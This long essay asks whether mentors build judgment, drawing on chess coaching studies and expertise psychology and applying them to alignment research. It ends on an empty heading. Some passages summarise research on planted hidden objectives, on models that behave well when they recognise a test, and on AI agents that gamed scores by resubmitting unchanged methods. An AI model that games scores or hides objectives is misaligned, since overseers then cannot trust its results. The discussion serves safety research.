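Botvinnik and Dvoretsky taught many champions, but their pupils were unusually promising before they arrived. To find out what a coach adds, researchers have to compare many players on a common measure of strength. The Elo rating provides one. It rises when a player wins, falls when she loses, and changes more when the result is surprising. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their average score. A player rated 200 points above her opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76 points a game, where a draw counts as half a point.

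### Hours alone and years with a coach

*The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues, 2005) surveyed two groups of tournament players, about 400 in all, on how they had spent their time on chess over the years. Hours of serious solitary study predicted ratings better than tournament play or formal instruction did. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of solitary study in their first decade of serious chess, nearly five times as much as intermediate players.

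Charness later reanalysed the raw data with Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (2019). They combined study, tournament play and the number of chess books a player owned into a measure of serious activity, and private and group lessons into a measure of instruction. They estimated that one standard deviation more serious activity went with a peak rating about 166 points higher, and one standard deviation more instruction with a peak rating about 51 points higher. So players who'd had more lessons tended to be stronger than others who had studied and competed as much, but not by a lot.

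Even some of that may not be due to the teacher. Group lessons predicted higher ratings, but the link almost vanished when Burgoyne and colleagues also adjusted for books and for the age at which a player became serious about chess. Players who start young have more group lessons, so the early start may explain the link. The adjustment could also understate the effect of lessons if teachers lead their pupils to buy books. Private lessons still predicted higher ratings after the same adjustment.

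Coaching might also help indirectly, by making a player's own study more productive. Ericsson and Charness suggested in 1994 that studying games alone is probably less effective than studying under a skilled teacher. If so, an extra hour of study should raise a coached player's rating by more than an uncoached player's. Burgoyne and colleagues found no sign of this. Players who studied one standard deviation more were rated about 79 points higher, and the Burgoyne figures imply that one standard deviation more private coaching changed that difference by between −33 and +12 points. That seems to rule out a large boost, but people remember their study and their lessons imperfectly, and those errors make this kind of effect especially hard to detect.

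The survey also measured coaching crudely. It recorded years of lessons, so three years with a club volunteer counted the same as three years with Dvoretsky. It left out informal teaching, such as lessons from a parent who plays chess, so some of the players without a coach may have had plenty of help.

### From 3,000 hours to 23,000

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 players at clubs and tournaments in Buenos Aires. Players who had ever had a coach were rated 168 points higher than players who had done as much group practice without one (95% confidence interval 79 to 257). Group practice meant studying or playing with other people, including in tournaments. Ten times as much group practice was associated with a rating 243 points higher, so having had a coach was associated with about the same rating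 difference as doing five times as much group practice.

The 168-point effect is far larger than in the other data, and probably an overestimate. The equation that produced it adjusts only for group practice. Starting age seems to matter a lot: about one in four players who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 became an international master or grandmaster, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. If early starters in Argentina were also more likely to have coaches, some of the 168 points are due to starting early rather than to coaching.

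In Buenos Aires, group practice predicted ratings somewhat better than solitary study, though the difference could be due to chance. Charness and colleagues had found the reverse. Gobet and Campitelli point out that opponents often analyse a game together afterwards, and that a player can learn a lot this way from someone stronger. A weaker player who does this regularly gets something like free coaching.

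Players differed widely in how much time they needed to become masters. Gobet and Campitelli calculated how many hours 34 players had spent on chess before they reached a rating of 2200, the usual mark of a master. The average was 11,053 hours, but one player needed only 3,016 and another needed 23,608. At 20 hours a week, that is about three years and nearly 23 years. The slowest player reported 22 times as many hours of solitary study as the fastest. Some others had spent more than 25,000 hours on chess without becoming masters.

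### The dispute over deliberate practice

These differences fit poorly with a well-known theory. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) argued that people become experts through deliberate practice, meaning effortful activities they choose in order to improve their performance. In their view, even differences between elite performers depend closely on how much deliberate practice each has done.

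A 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variance (a measure of how widely results spread) in performance at games. The figure was 21% for music, 18% for sports, 4% for education and less than 1% for other professions. Any predictor looks weak when performance is hard to measure, so the low figures don't show that practice is useless at work. For chess alone, a reanalysis by Hambrick and his colleagues (2014) put the share at 34% after correcting for measurement error. On that estimate, players with the same hours of practice would still differ about 81% as much as players in general.

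Defenders of deliberate practice reply that critics lump it together with less effective training. For example, a player who covers the moves of a game and writes down her reasons is training differently from one who spends an hour clicking through games. This complaint is fair for many of the studies in a broad meta-analysis, but less convincing for chess, because Charness and colleagues modelled their interviews on Ericsson's own, and Ericsson called their results "the most compelling and detailed evidence" for his theory. When Burgoyne and colleagues reanalysed those results, they could explain 63% of the variance in peak ratings only by including tournaments, books, lessons and starting age along with study.

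A newer study gives the defenders better support. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) covers 44,213 players on Chess.com, which recorded their activities as they happened. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but each hour of activities closer to deliberate practice went with 3.61 times as much improvement as an hour of play. Players do so little of this practice that the first few hours may help more than later ones would, so the ratio isn't a reason to give up playing. Even if the kind of practice matters a great deal, large differences can remain between people who practise in the same way.

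### Why the diaries can't settle it

Most of this evidence depends on memory. A 45-year-old filling in Gobet and Campitelli's questionnaire had to say how many hours a week she had studied at 14. If she couldn't remember, she may have guessed from how good she is now, which would lead strong players to overstate their practice. Burgoyne and colleagues note that players could also understate it, because a player who is proud of her talent may report less work than she did.

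Even accurate diaries would not show whether study causes improvement. A player who improves quickly may study more because she enjoys winning. Players who work hard without improving tend to quit, so surveys of tournament players miss them. A Dutch study that followed young players in a national training programme found that studying chess helped those who later dropped out as much as those who stayed. But the programme had selected them because they were already among the best for their age, so the study can't show what happened to the many who gave up earlier. The records from Chess.com don't rely on players' memories, but people may still practise hardest when they are most ambitious.

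The effect of coaching is even harder to assess, because none of these studies assigned players to coaches at random. Good coaches choose promising pupils, just as good scientists do, which makes coaching look more effective than it is. But some players may hire a coach because they have stopped improving, which has the opposite effect.

### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

One part of a coach's job is to be a strong opponent whenever the pupil wants to practise, and the spread of chess computers provided something close to an experiment on that part. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977, but a Western embargo on electronics kept such machines out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to compare Western European and Soviet players between 1970 and 2000, with data on over 20,000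 players and 500,000 tournament games.

Like Waldinger in his study of the 1933 dismissals, Gaessler and Piezunka compared how much each group changed. If ratings rose by 30 points in the West after 1977 and by 19 points in the Soviet Union, for example, they would attribute the 11-point difference to the computers. Their actual estimate, which also accounted for players' ages and lasting differences between individuals, was about 11 points. A gain of that size would raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%.

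This small gain is an average over everyone who could have bought a machine. If only a third of Western players trained with one, and nobody else benefited, that third would have gained about 33 points on average.

The timing is consistent with an effect of computers. Players in the two regions developed at a similar rate before 1977, the Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap closed after 1989. But the comparison covers only two regions, and anything else that helped Western players in those years would look like an effect of computers. Gaessler and Piezunka also calculated their uncertainty as if each player were a separate case, although computers reached whole regions at once, so the estimate is probably less precise than it appears.

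Comparisons within the regions are more persuasive. Only players weaker than the best machine available at the time improved. Players also gained more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find, and players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments. One would expect all of this if the machines were substitutes for human training partners. Players also seemed to improve more with the white pieces, which they usually took against the early machines, but that difference could be chance.

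Chess computers let players of any strength practise as much as they wanted, at any hour, but made few of the mistakes that humans make. Western players with access to the machines became less successful at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Someone who practises against an opponent that rarely blunders gets little experience of spotting blunders unprompted, as players must in a tournament.

*The role of practice in chess* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2007), by contrast, found that books and databases of games were important for reaching a high level, but playing programs were not. The two results may be compatible, because most studies of individual players would miss an average gain of 11 points.

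Later machines were strong enough to help the best players too. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, reports that elite players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when personal computers and the internet spread, and again in the late 2010s, with engines based on neural networks. Ratings are an unreliable guide to such general progress. They depend on results against other rated players, so they need not change if everyone improves by the same amount.

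Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, conclude that players at every level used the much better engines that became freely available in late 2020, and that weaker players gained most. By the end of 2021, draws had become about four percentage points more common, although the spread of ratings had hardly changed. The pandemic changed how people played at about the same time, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Relying on ratings is also a problem for any study of coaching, because coaching could matter a great deal and barely show in them if nearly all serious young players have good coaches.

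### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

A chess engine that plays better than any human contains, in some sense, knowledge that no coach has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to pass some of this knowledge on. They worked with AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without being taught human ideas about good play.

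AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, like the activations that the junior researcher's probe reads. Schut and colleagues searched these numbers for patterns associated with a particular plan, which they called concepts, and preferred those that used the fewest numbers. Most concepts found this way would be useless for teaching, because strong players already know them or because they are too obscure to help anyone.

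The researchers therefore applied two filters. They kept a concept only if it contained information that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also tried teaching each concept to another AI system that didn't have it, and kept only those that helped that system with a related task. They then picked positions that illustrated the remaining concepts well. In one, most players would capture with a rook on the edge of the board, on the side where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row so it can regroup its pieces on the other side.

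Four leading grandmasters took a test in which they chose moves in positions like this. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, and took a second test, in which all four chose AlphaZero's move more often. Nobody had explained the idea to them in words, so they had to work it out from examples, as a visitor to a laboratory might from watching an expert.

The result is encouraging but weak. Schut and colleagues compared the grandmasters with their own earlier performance, without a control group that practised on similar positions but didn't see AlphaZero's answers. The grandmasters may have done better partly because they had warmed up, or had realised that the obvious move was usually wrong. If each had only a 50% chance of improving, all four would still improve about 6% of the time. The grandmasters were also scored on agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite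 the same as playing better. A grandmaster who has learned to find surprising queen retreats in selected positions may not win more games.

### What is left for the coach

A player with an engine may still need a coach to decide what she should work on, even though she no longer needs one to tell her whether a move was good. An engine can find thirty inaccuracies in her last five games, and most of them won't be worth an hour of her time. A coach can see that she keeps misjudging the same kind of endgame and have her practise that. Choosing what to practise depends partly on knowing what she is ready to learn, which Schut and colleagues tried to estimate with their AI student. Their method suggests that software could take over some of this work, though they needed four of the world's best players to test whether it had chosen well.

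Coaches can also diagnose the habits behind a player's mistakes. An engine can show that a move loses a pawn, but not whether the player missed the opponent's reply, saw it and misjudged it, or moved too fast because she was nervous. A coach can find out by asking her to talk through the position, provided she hasn't already seen the engine's answer.

*What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, an essay by a mathematician, makes a similar point about learning to choose problems in mathematics. It recommends building one's own judgment before using the machine, and treats "being wrong in front of someone better" as essential for a learner. It has no data on learners, and the evidence from chess is mixed. Some prominent players have taught themselves, and Burgoyne and colleagues found only a modest benefit from instruction.

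The best reason to have a coach may be that coaches motivate players to practice. If the efficient kinds of practice are several times as good as playing, and players still spend more than 90% of their time playing, they probably aren't held back by a lack of information. Deliberate practice is hard and often unpleasant. A pupil who has to show her coach four annotated games next week, including a loss, is more likely to annotate them. None of these studies measured this effect separately from the rest of what coaches do, so its size is unknown.

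A coach can do any of these jobs without being the stronger player. If the coach misjudges a position, the pupil can find out from an engine in seconds, but alignment researchers can't check most of their mentors' advice this way.

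## Which conditions for learning judgment does alignment research meet?

A chess player will probably find out if their coach is bad. In some other occupations, people work for decades and grow more confident without getting better. Psychologists attribute much of this difference to the work rather than to the people who do it.

### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) asks when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote it together, having expected to disagree. In the 1950s, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. He went on feeling sure even after the training school's records showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of a single plan,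 ran through it in their heads and went ahead if it seemed to work.

They agreed that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, like a chess master's when he notices a weak pawn at a glance. To develop it, a person needs a situation with cues that are reliably connected with what happens next, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Skill can develop even when chance affects the results. Poker players can become skilled because good bets pay off more often, even though any one of them may lose.

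Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and compiled a list of signs, some of which weren't yet in the nursing or medical literature. One of the researchers and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and created a course for new nurses. This tacit knowledge could be written down once somebody asked the right questions. The nurses had been able to acquire it because a baby with an infection soon became visibly ill.

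Philip Tetlock found that experts who made long-term political and economic forecasts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the events were too complex for anyone to forecast, so more experience wouldn't have helped.

Kahneman and Klein found no inner sign that separates a skilled judgment from a plausible guess, so a person can't tell which she has made by how confident she feels. They also think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing fraud. A research mentor could likewise be excellent at debugging and no better than a beginner at choosing projects, and her success at debugging would make her students trust her about both.

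In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that psychologists had disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who found experts unimpressive had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had studied fields such as physics, whose subject matter is stable. Kahneman and Klein report that he listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants as performing well, and stockbrokers, court judges, admissions officers and intelligence analysts as performing badly. Doctors and nurses were on both lists.

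AI models don't fit neatly into either group. They behave, sometimes surprisingly, but an experimenter can put the same question to the same model a thousand times, which no psychologist can do with a patient. That should make a single model's behaviour easier to learn about than a person's, though it doesn't help much with the next model.

### How feedback can mislead

Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His favourite example was an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting people, and every case made him more confident.

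*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains wickedness as a mismatch between the setting where someone learns something and the setting where she uses it. In one example, a manager hires only applicants with high test scores. He never sees how the others would have done, so he can't learn whether the test is any good. If he also gives the people he hires excellent training, they will do well and the test will look better than it is.

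A research mentor can easily end up in the manager's position. She turns down a project and never learns how it would have turned out. She spends more time on the projects she likes, which makes them more likely to succeed, and concludes that she has good taste. If she tried an approach years ago and it failed, she may steer every student away from it, so nobody discovers that it works on newer models. More experience won't necessarily correct these errors, because it comes from the same skewed sample.

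### Five conditions

According to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*, psychologists now broadly agree that expert judgment is real but develops only under certain conditions. Five conditions matter for learning judgment from a teacher.

Learning judgment requires a success criterion, because otherwise the only feedback is the teacher's opinion. Feedback has to be prompt, so that the learner still remembers her reasoning and can connect it with the result. She needs many comparable cases, since one success or failure could be luck. The task has to be stable enough that a cue she learned last year means the same thing this year. Finally, her teachers must have shown their skill independently of their reputation.

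The last condition follows from Kahneman and Klein's point about confidence, though they don't list it because they were asking how people learn from experience rather than from each other. An apprentice can see how sure her mentor is, but that confidence is weak evidence that the mentor is right. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion of them. He and Kahneman accept this only if there is evidence that the opinion reflects real success.

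| Condition | Building a TEA laser | Surgery | Chess | Alignment: scored fixes and planted answers | Alignment: more capable systems and most conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Yes, the laser fires | For complications, but not for unnecessary operations | Yes, the result of the game | Yes, though often only a stand-in for what matters | None yet |
| Prompt feedback | Yes, at each attempt | Seconds for bleeding, weeks for complications, perhaps never for the choice to operate | Hours for a game, seconds with an engine | Often hours or days | Years, if ever |
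| Many comparable cases | Few lasers, but repeated attempts | Hundreds of operations | Thousands of games and positions | Many where experiments are cheap | Few |
| Stable task | Yes, for a given design | Mostly, until the equipment changes | Yes | Only until models or tests change | No |
| Teachers whose skill has been shown | Yes, they own a working laser | Partly, through patients' results and blind ratings of technique | Yes, by rating | Rarely, though a test is possible | No |

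The entries are judgment calls, and people can still learn judgment when one condition is missing. The laser builders had few lasers to learn from, but this hardly mattered because they could easily tell whether a laser worked.

Chess meets all five conditions, yet the evidence that coaching makes players much stronger was modest. This may be because a pupil who can check her coach's skill can usually check her own moves the same way, and may learn without him. A newcomer to a field with no success criterion needs a mentor more, but has less reason to believe what the mentor tells her. Alignment research contains both situations, sometimes within one project. The junior researcher from the first section can check her probe on statements that somebody has labelled true or false, but not on the ones she would most like to use it on, which nobody knows how to label.

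### Answers that somebody planted

An experimenter can create a success criterion by building a known answer into a model. She might train the model to pursue a hidden objective, such as flattering whoever grades it, and give it to people who don't know the objective. They study its behaviour and activations, name the objective they think it has, and then find out whether they were right.

This meets most of the five conditions. The answer doesn't depend on a mentor's opinion, and the investigators can learn it as soon as they have given their own. A mentor can take the same test as her students, which would show whether she is better at it than they are. But someone has to build each model, so there may be few cases, and investigators who have seen several models from one experimenter may learn that person's habits instead of how to investigate.

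Investigators also know there is something to find, like a chess player given a selected position, so they may search harder than they otherwise would. The experimenter can reduce this problem by including some models with nothing planted. Investigators then have to decide when to stop looking, which is a large part of research judgment.

A planted objective may also differ from one that a model acquired by itself. The experimenter planted it with a method she understands, probably over a short period of training, and it may leave more obvious traces. Weber's critics faced the same objection when they tested their bars with artificial pulses, but their tests were probably still good evidence because physicists had a theory of what a gravitational wave should do to a metal bar. Nobody has an equally good theory of what a naturally acquired hidden objective should look like inside a language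 model, so finding planted objectives is weaker evidence that an investigator could find naturally acquired ones.

### Ten failures with a score

Some alignment problems already have public tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten such problems to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours.

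The score was designed to be hard to game. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents never saw the test questions. For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half the gap. The researchers then took the geometric mean across tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten problems, the best methods improved results on a further test that the agents hadn't been told about.

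For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, and two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but couldn't run it and revise it. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas.

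This result is weaker evidence of the researchers' judgment than it appears. The agents' best method was the best of roughly 150, while people submitted about four ideas per problem. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, the agents would still win on any one problem about 97% of the time, and on all seven about 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues say this is partly why they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

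Another result bears more directly on mentors. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. An idea could score zero and still be partly useful, because a method that closes half the gap on two tests but does nothing on a third gets a zero. But the researchers had published on these problems and presumably submitted ideas they expected to work.

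Chen and colleagues also compared 30 searches that they started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This casts some doubt on the value of mentors, whose most visible job is to suggest a direction. But the agents could drop the suggestion after giving it a fair try, and all of them had read the same survey of earlier work. An agent that can test dozens of methods also soon makes up for a poor start, while a student with time for four experiments in a summer doesn't, so a good suggestion could help her much more.

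Even here, a researcher could learn the wrong lesson from the feedback. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. A junior researcher who reruns an experiment with new random seeds until it works is doing much the same, perhaps without realizing it. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. Similarly, the judgment a mentor learned from one popular benchmark might not carry over to other work.

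### Where nobody has the answer

Suppose a laboratory builds a tool for detecting hidden objectives, runs it on its newest model and finds nothing. This is good news if the tool works, but the laboratory can't show that it works on this model without already knowing whether the model has a hidden objective. Collins described this problem, the experimenter's regress, in the dispute over Weber's bars. The laboratory can calibrate the tool on planted objectives, but that settles whether the tool works only if people agree that the planted objectives resemble real ones.

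Everybody can agree on how to calculate the scores in the study by Chen and colleagues, so the regress doesn't affect them. It returns when someone asks whether a good score means the model is safe, since a model might behave well because it recognises a test. With larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the models more aware of being evaluated, but they then had to trust their measure of that awareness. They describe their tests as proxies for how a model would behave in real use.

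Most claims about systems more capable than today's have no success criterion yet. A researcher may argue that a method of supervising models will still work when the model knows far more than its supervisors. She can test the method on current models, but her claim is about models that don't exist. Hogarth and colleagues would call this a wicked learning environment because part of the target setting is missing from the learning setting. They note that people usually assume the two settings match, and that even someone who knows data are missing may have no good way to correct for the gap.

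A researcher can shrink this gap a little. Chen and colleagues applied their best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on, and the methods still helped. They also suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict each generation's failures from what people knew about the previous one. A mentor could test herself in the same way. Hogarth and colleagues accept that a changing environment can still be kind if the changes follow a pattern people can learn, as the seasons do. But there have been few generations of large language models, and the next one might not follow the pattern of the earlier ones.

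Conceptual work, such as defining what it would mean for a model to report honestly what it knows, is mostly in the same position. Parts of it can be checked, since a reader can verify a proof and a single counterexample may refute a definition. But a correct proof about a definition doesn't show that the definition captures the right thing, and researchers decide that largely by argument.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing this kind of work could produce research that looks compelling but contains serious errors which neither the agents nor the people checking them notice. If the research found no solution, people would at least know it had failed. A mentor and an apprentice could miss an error just as easily, especially if the apprentice learned from the mentor what a convincing argument looks like.

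### How well do researchers predict results?

If experienced AI researchers could reliably predict the results of experiments, that would be good evidence of judgment, even in a field with few other tests of it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 researchers which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, and five researchers judged each pair. Most had published on the topic they judged. The researchers had written an average of nearly 19 papers each, and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

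The majority of the five researchers was right about 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so the researchers may have had some skill. Individually, they agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. The researchers therefore seem to have agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

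Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher on each topic, and together these five were correct on 60% of the pairs. The paper treats this as a ceiling for human performance. But the five were chosen and scored on the same pairs, so their result isn't evidence of skill. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

There are reasons not to judge the experts too harshly. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. Nine minutes is also much less time than a mentor spends on a student's project, and a mentor can ask for a quick pilot experiment before deciding.

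Results in AI research are more predictable than Tetlock's political events, though. Wen and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs of ideas with known winners and gave it relevant papers to read. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about half before training. On the 45 pairs that the researchers judged, it got 29 right to their 22, a difference that could be chance. Chance can't explain its score on the larger test. Either the descriptions of the ideas contained real cues about which would win, or the model had found some quirk in how researchers write about winning ideas. Wen and colleagues tested many such quirks and found that few mattered much, but they couldn't rule out all of them.

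If the cues are real, the experts may have missed them because they lacked the right kind of practice. The model saw 6,000 comparable cases and the right answer to each. A researcher may see a few dozen such comparisons in a year, mostly in published papers, when she already knows the result. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Language models predicted the effect of a new change to an AI system considerably better when they had the results of earlier experiments on the same system. Adding those results could help more than switching to a different model or letting the model reason for longer.

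Kahneman and Klein offer another explanation for the model's advantage, which is that a formula applies weak cues the same way every time and people are bad at doing so. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. So AI researchers might know roughly what to look for and still predict poorly because they apply that knowledge inconsistently.

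Training on results alone raised the model's accuracy to 77%, but training on results together with its own written reasoning left it at about 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor because the model had no skill when it wrote it. Human learners differ from the model in many ways, but they too could be worse off with a confident explanation from someone who can't predict results than with no explanation.

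Researchers also judge ideas differently after somebody has tried them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from other experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas on paper and then scored the finished projects. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness on paper, against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. After the experiments, the model's average fell to 4.13 while the experts' barely changed, at 4.78, although the remaining difference could be chance.

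Reviewers may have misjudged the experts' ideas even though the average score changed little, because overrating half of them and underrating the rest by the same amount would cancel out. The large fall for the model's ideas shows that experienced readers can be misled by a proposal that sounds good. This weakness may matter more than it used to, because mentors now see many proposals that students have written with an AI model's help.

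### What this says about alignment mentors

None of these studies tested alignment mentors as mentors. Wen and colleagues included "alignment" as one of five topics, with between 6 and 12 pairs, but did not report its accuracy separately. Published methods that researchers can rank on benchmarks are also the most measurable part of the field. The researchers Chen and colleagues studied were more like the people who mentor newcomers, but they proposed ideas instead of predicting results. Chen and colleagues also accept that stronger researchers might have done better.

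The most relevant evidence covers only six safety experiments. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers predicted the results of each experiment, and they were often wrong even though one of them was running it. Knowing a project well evidently doesn't guarantee good predictions about it, but six experiments are far too few to show how good a typical mentor is.

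Prediction is also only part of what a mentor does. The junior researcher with the probe already has her surprising result and needs someone who can estimate the chance that it's an artefact. A mentor who has seen many artefacts and found out what caused them might be good at this even if she can't predict which of two methods will win. Kahneman and Klein would expect a mentor to be better at some judgments than others. It's reasonable to conclude that a long publication record isn't enough reason to trust a mentor's predictions, since the researchers in these studies had published too. It would be unfair to conclude that mentors have no judgment.

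### Eighty-five outcomes

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular mentor has judgment could write down her predictions and count how many come true. An illustrative calculation shows how long this would take. Suppose she makes yes-or-no predictions, each with an even chance of being right if she has no skill, and that she is really right 65% of the time. The person checking wants no more than a 5% chance of mistaking a coin-tosser for someone whose accuracy differs from a coin's, in either direction. He also wants an 80% chance of detecting the mentor's skill. The number of independent predictions he needs is approximately

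*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]²

which comes to about 85. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

A mentor who makes one prediction a quarter, about as often as she might learn whether a whole project worked, will need more than 21 years to make 85. At five a week, she will need 17 weeks. Identifying a mentor who is right 75% of the time takes only about 29 predictions, while identifying one who is right 60% of the time takes about 194. The 25 researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues judged about nine pairs each, so the study could hardly have identified any skilled individual among them.

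Predictions are also rarely independent. If a mentor makes ten predictions about one data set and misunderstands the data, she may get all ten wrong for the same reason, so the ten count for little more than one. The person checking would then need more than 85 predictions. He also has to write them down before anyone sees the results, and include projects that the mentor turned down if he can persuade somebody to run them. Wen and colleagues report that carrying out 35 ideas from a study of AI-generated research took researchers an average of 103 hours per idea. At that rate, 85 ideas would take nearly 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

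Cheap experiments make the faster schedule realistic. The searches that Chen and colleagues ran produced roughly 150 scored methods per problem within two days, so a mentor who predicted whether each would beat the best score so far could collect 85 outcomes from a single problem. (She would have to beat a better rival than a coin, because most new methods don't set a record and she could do well by always answering no.)

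People want mentors mainly for decisions that come up once a quarter, such as which project to take on. A mentor might be right 65% of the time about next week's experiment but no better than chance about next year's project, and 17 weeks of predictions about experiments wouldn't reveal the difference. Collecting enough predictions about projects would take 21 years, and by then the AI models the mentor had learned from would be long out of date.

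## What has happened when alignment researchers tried apprenticeship?

In 2021 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, took on one apprentice to find out whether he could train someone to do his kind of work. He explained his reasons in *The Apprentice Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and later reported there that much of the experiment hadn't worked. Since then, programmes have paired hundreds of newcomers with mentors.

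### One mentor and one apprentice

Wentworth thought that problems nobody understands call for much the same general skills in every field. If specialised knowledge were enough, he reasoned, the specialists would already be making progress. He also thought it was easier to train people in many skills than to find people who already had them all. Suppose one person in ten has each of five skills, and the skills are unrelated. Only one person in 100,000 has all five, whereas training someone in five skills should take at most about five times as long as training her in one, provided that learning one doesn't make another harder. (Talents tend to go together, so the search is probably less hopeless than this.)

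Like Polanyi, Wentworth believed that teachers can't explain many of their key skills, often because they no longer notice them, so a student has to watch, try and get feedback, ideally every day. He also expected to benefit from what he called Bloom's two-sigma problem, the claim that one-on-one tutoring raises students' performance by about two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above roughly 98% of an ordinary class. The studies of chess coaching found no effect close to that size.

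Wentworth had planned to choose an apprentice at random from applicants with basic technical skills, because he wanted a method that would work again with other people. Before he could advertise, Aysajan posted an open request for a mentor. Aysajan taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. Wentworth accepted, though he worried a little that someone bold enough to post such a request might not be typical.

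Wentworth and Aysajan put off alignment itself, which Wentworth considered hard to practise in. Aysajan worked through part of a textbook on probability and looked for other systems that fitted its assumptions. They did writing exercises and discussed how to model a change in India's farm subsidies. Aysajan was also supposed to read lists of unsolved problems and a whole university course catalogue, then choose ten or twenty hard problems to work on. Wentworth didn't choose an outcome to measure because he expected success to be obvious.

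When a reader later asked how it had gone, Wentworth replied that the practice on hard problems had never properly started. He thought he had given Aysajan too much freedom, and that he should have assigned problems at first and taught problem choice later. He had also taught technical material before noticing that Aysajan lacked the more basic skill of thinking of a typical concrete example of an abstract idea. By then he had also mentored small teams, and he found that about three people working full-time on the same problem in one room stayed far more focused than people in other arrangements who got the same amount of his attention.

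This evidence is the mentor's account of one pair, and nobody can tell whether assigning problems would have made the apprenticeship succeed. Wentworth clearly learned from the attempt, because about half the mentoring exercises he later published were ones he had tested with Aysajan. Another reader described an apprentice in a different field who became world-class, but that mentor had been more selective in choosing an apprentice. Wentworth's revised order, with problem choice last, resembles surgical training, where residents do parts of many operations before they have the main say in who needs one.

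### Twelve hours with a mentor

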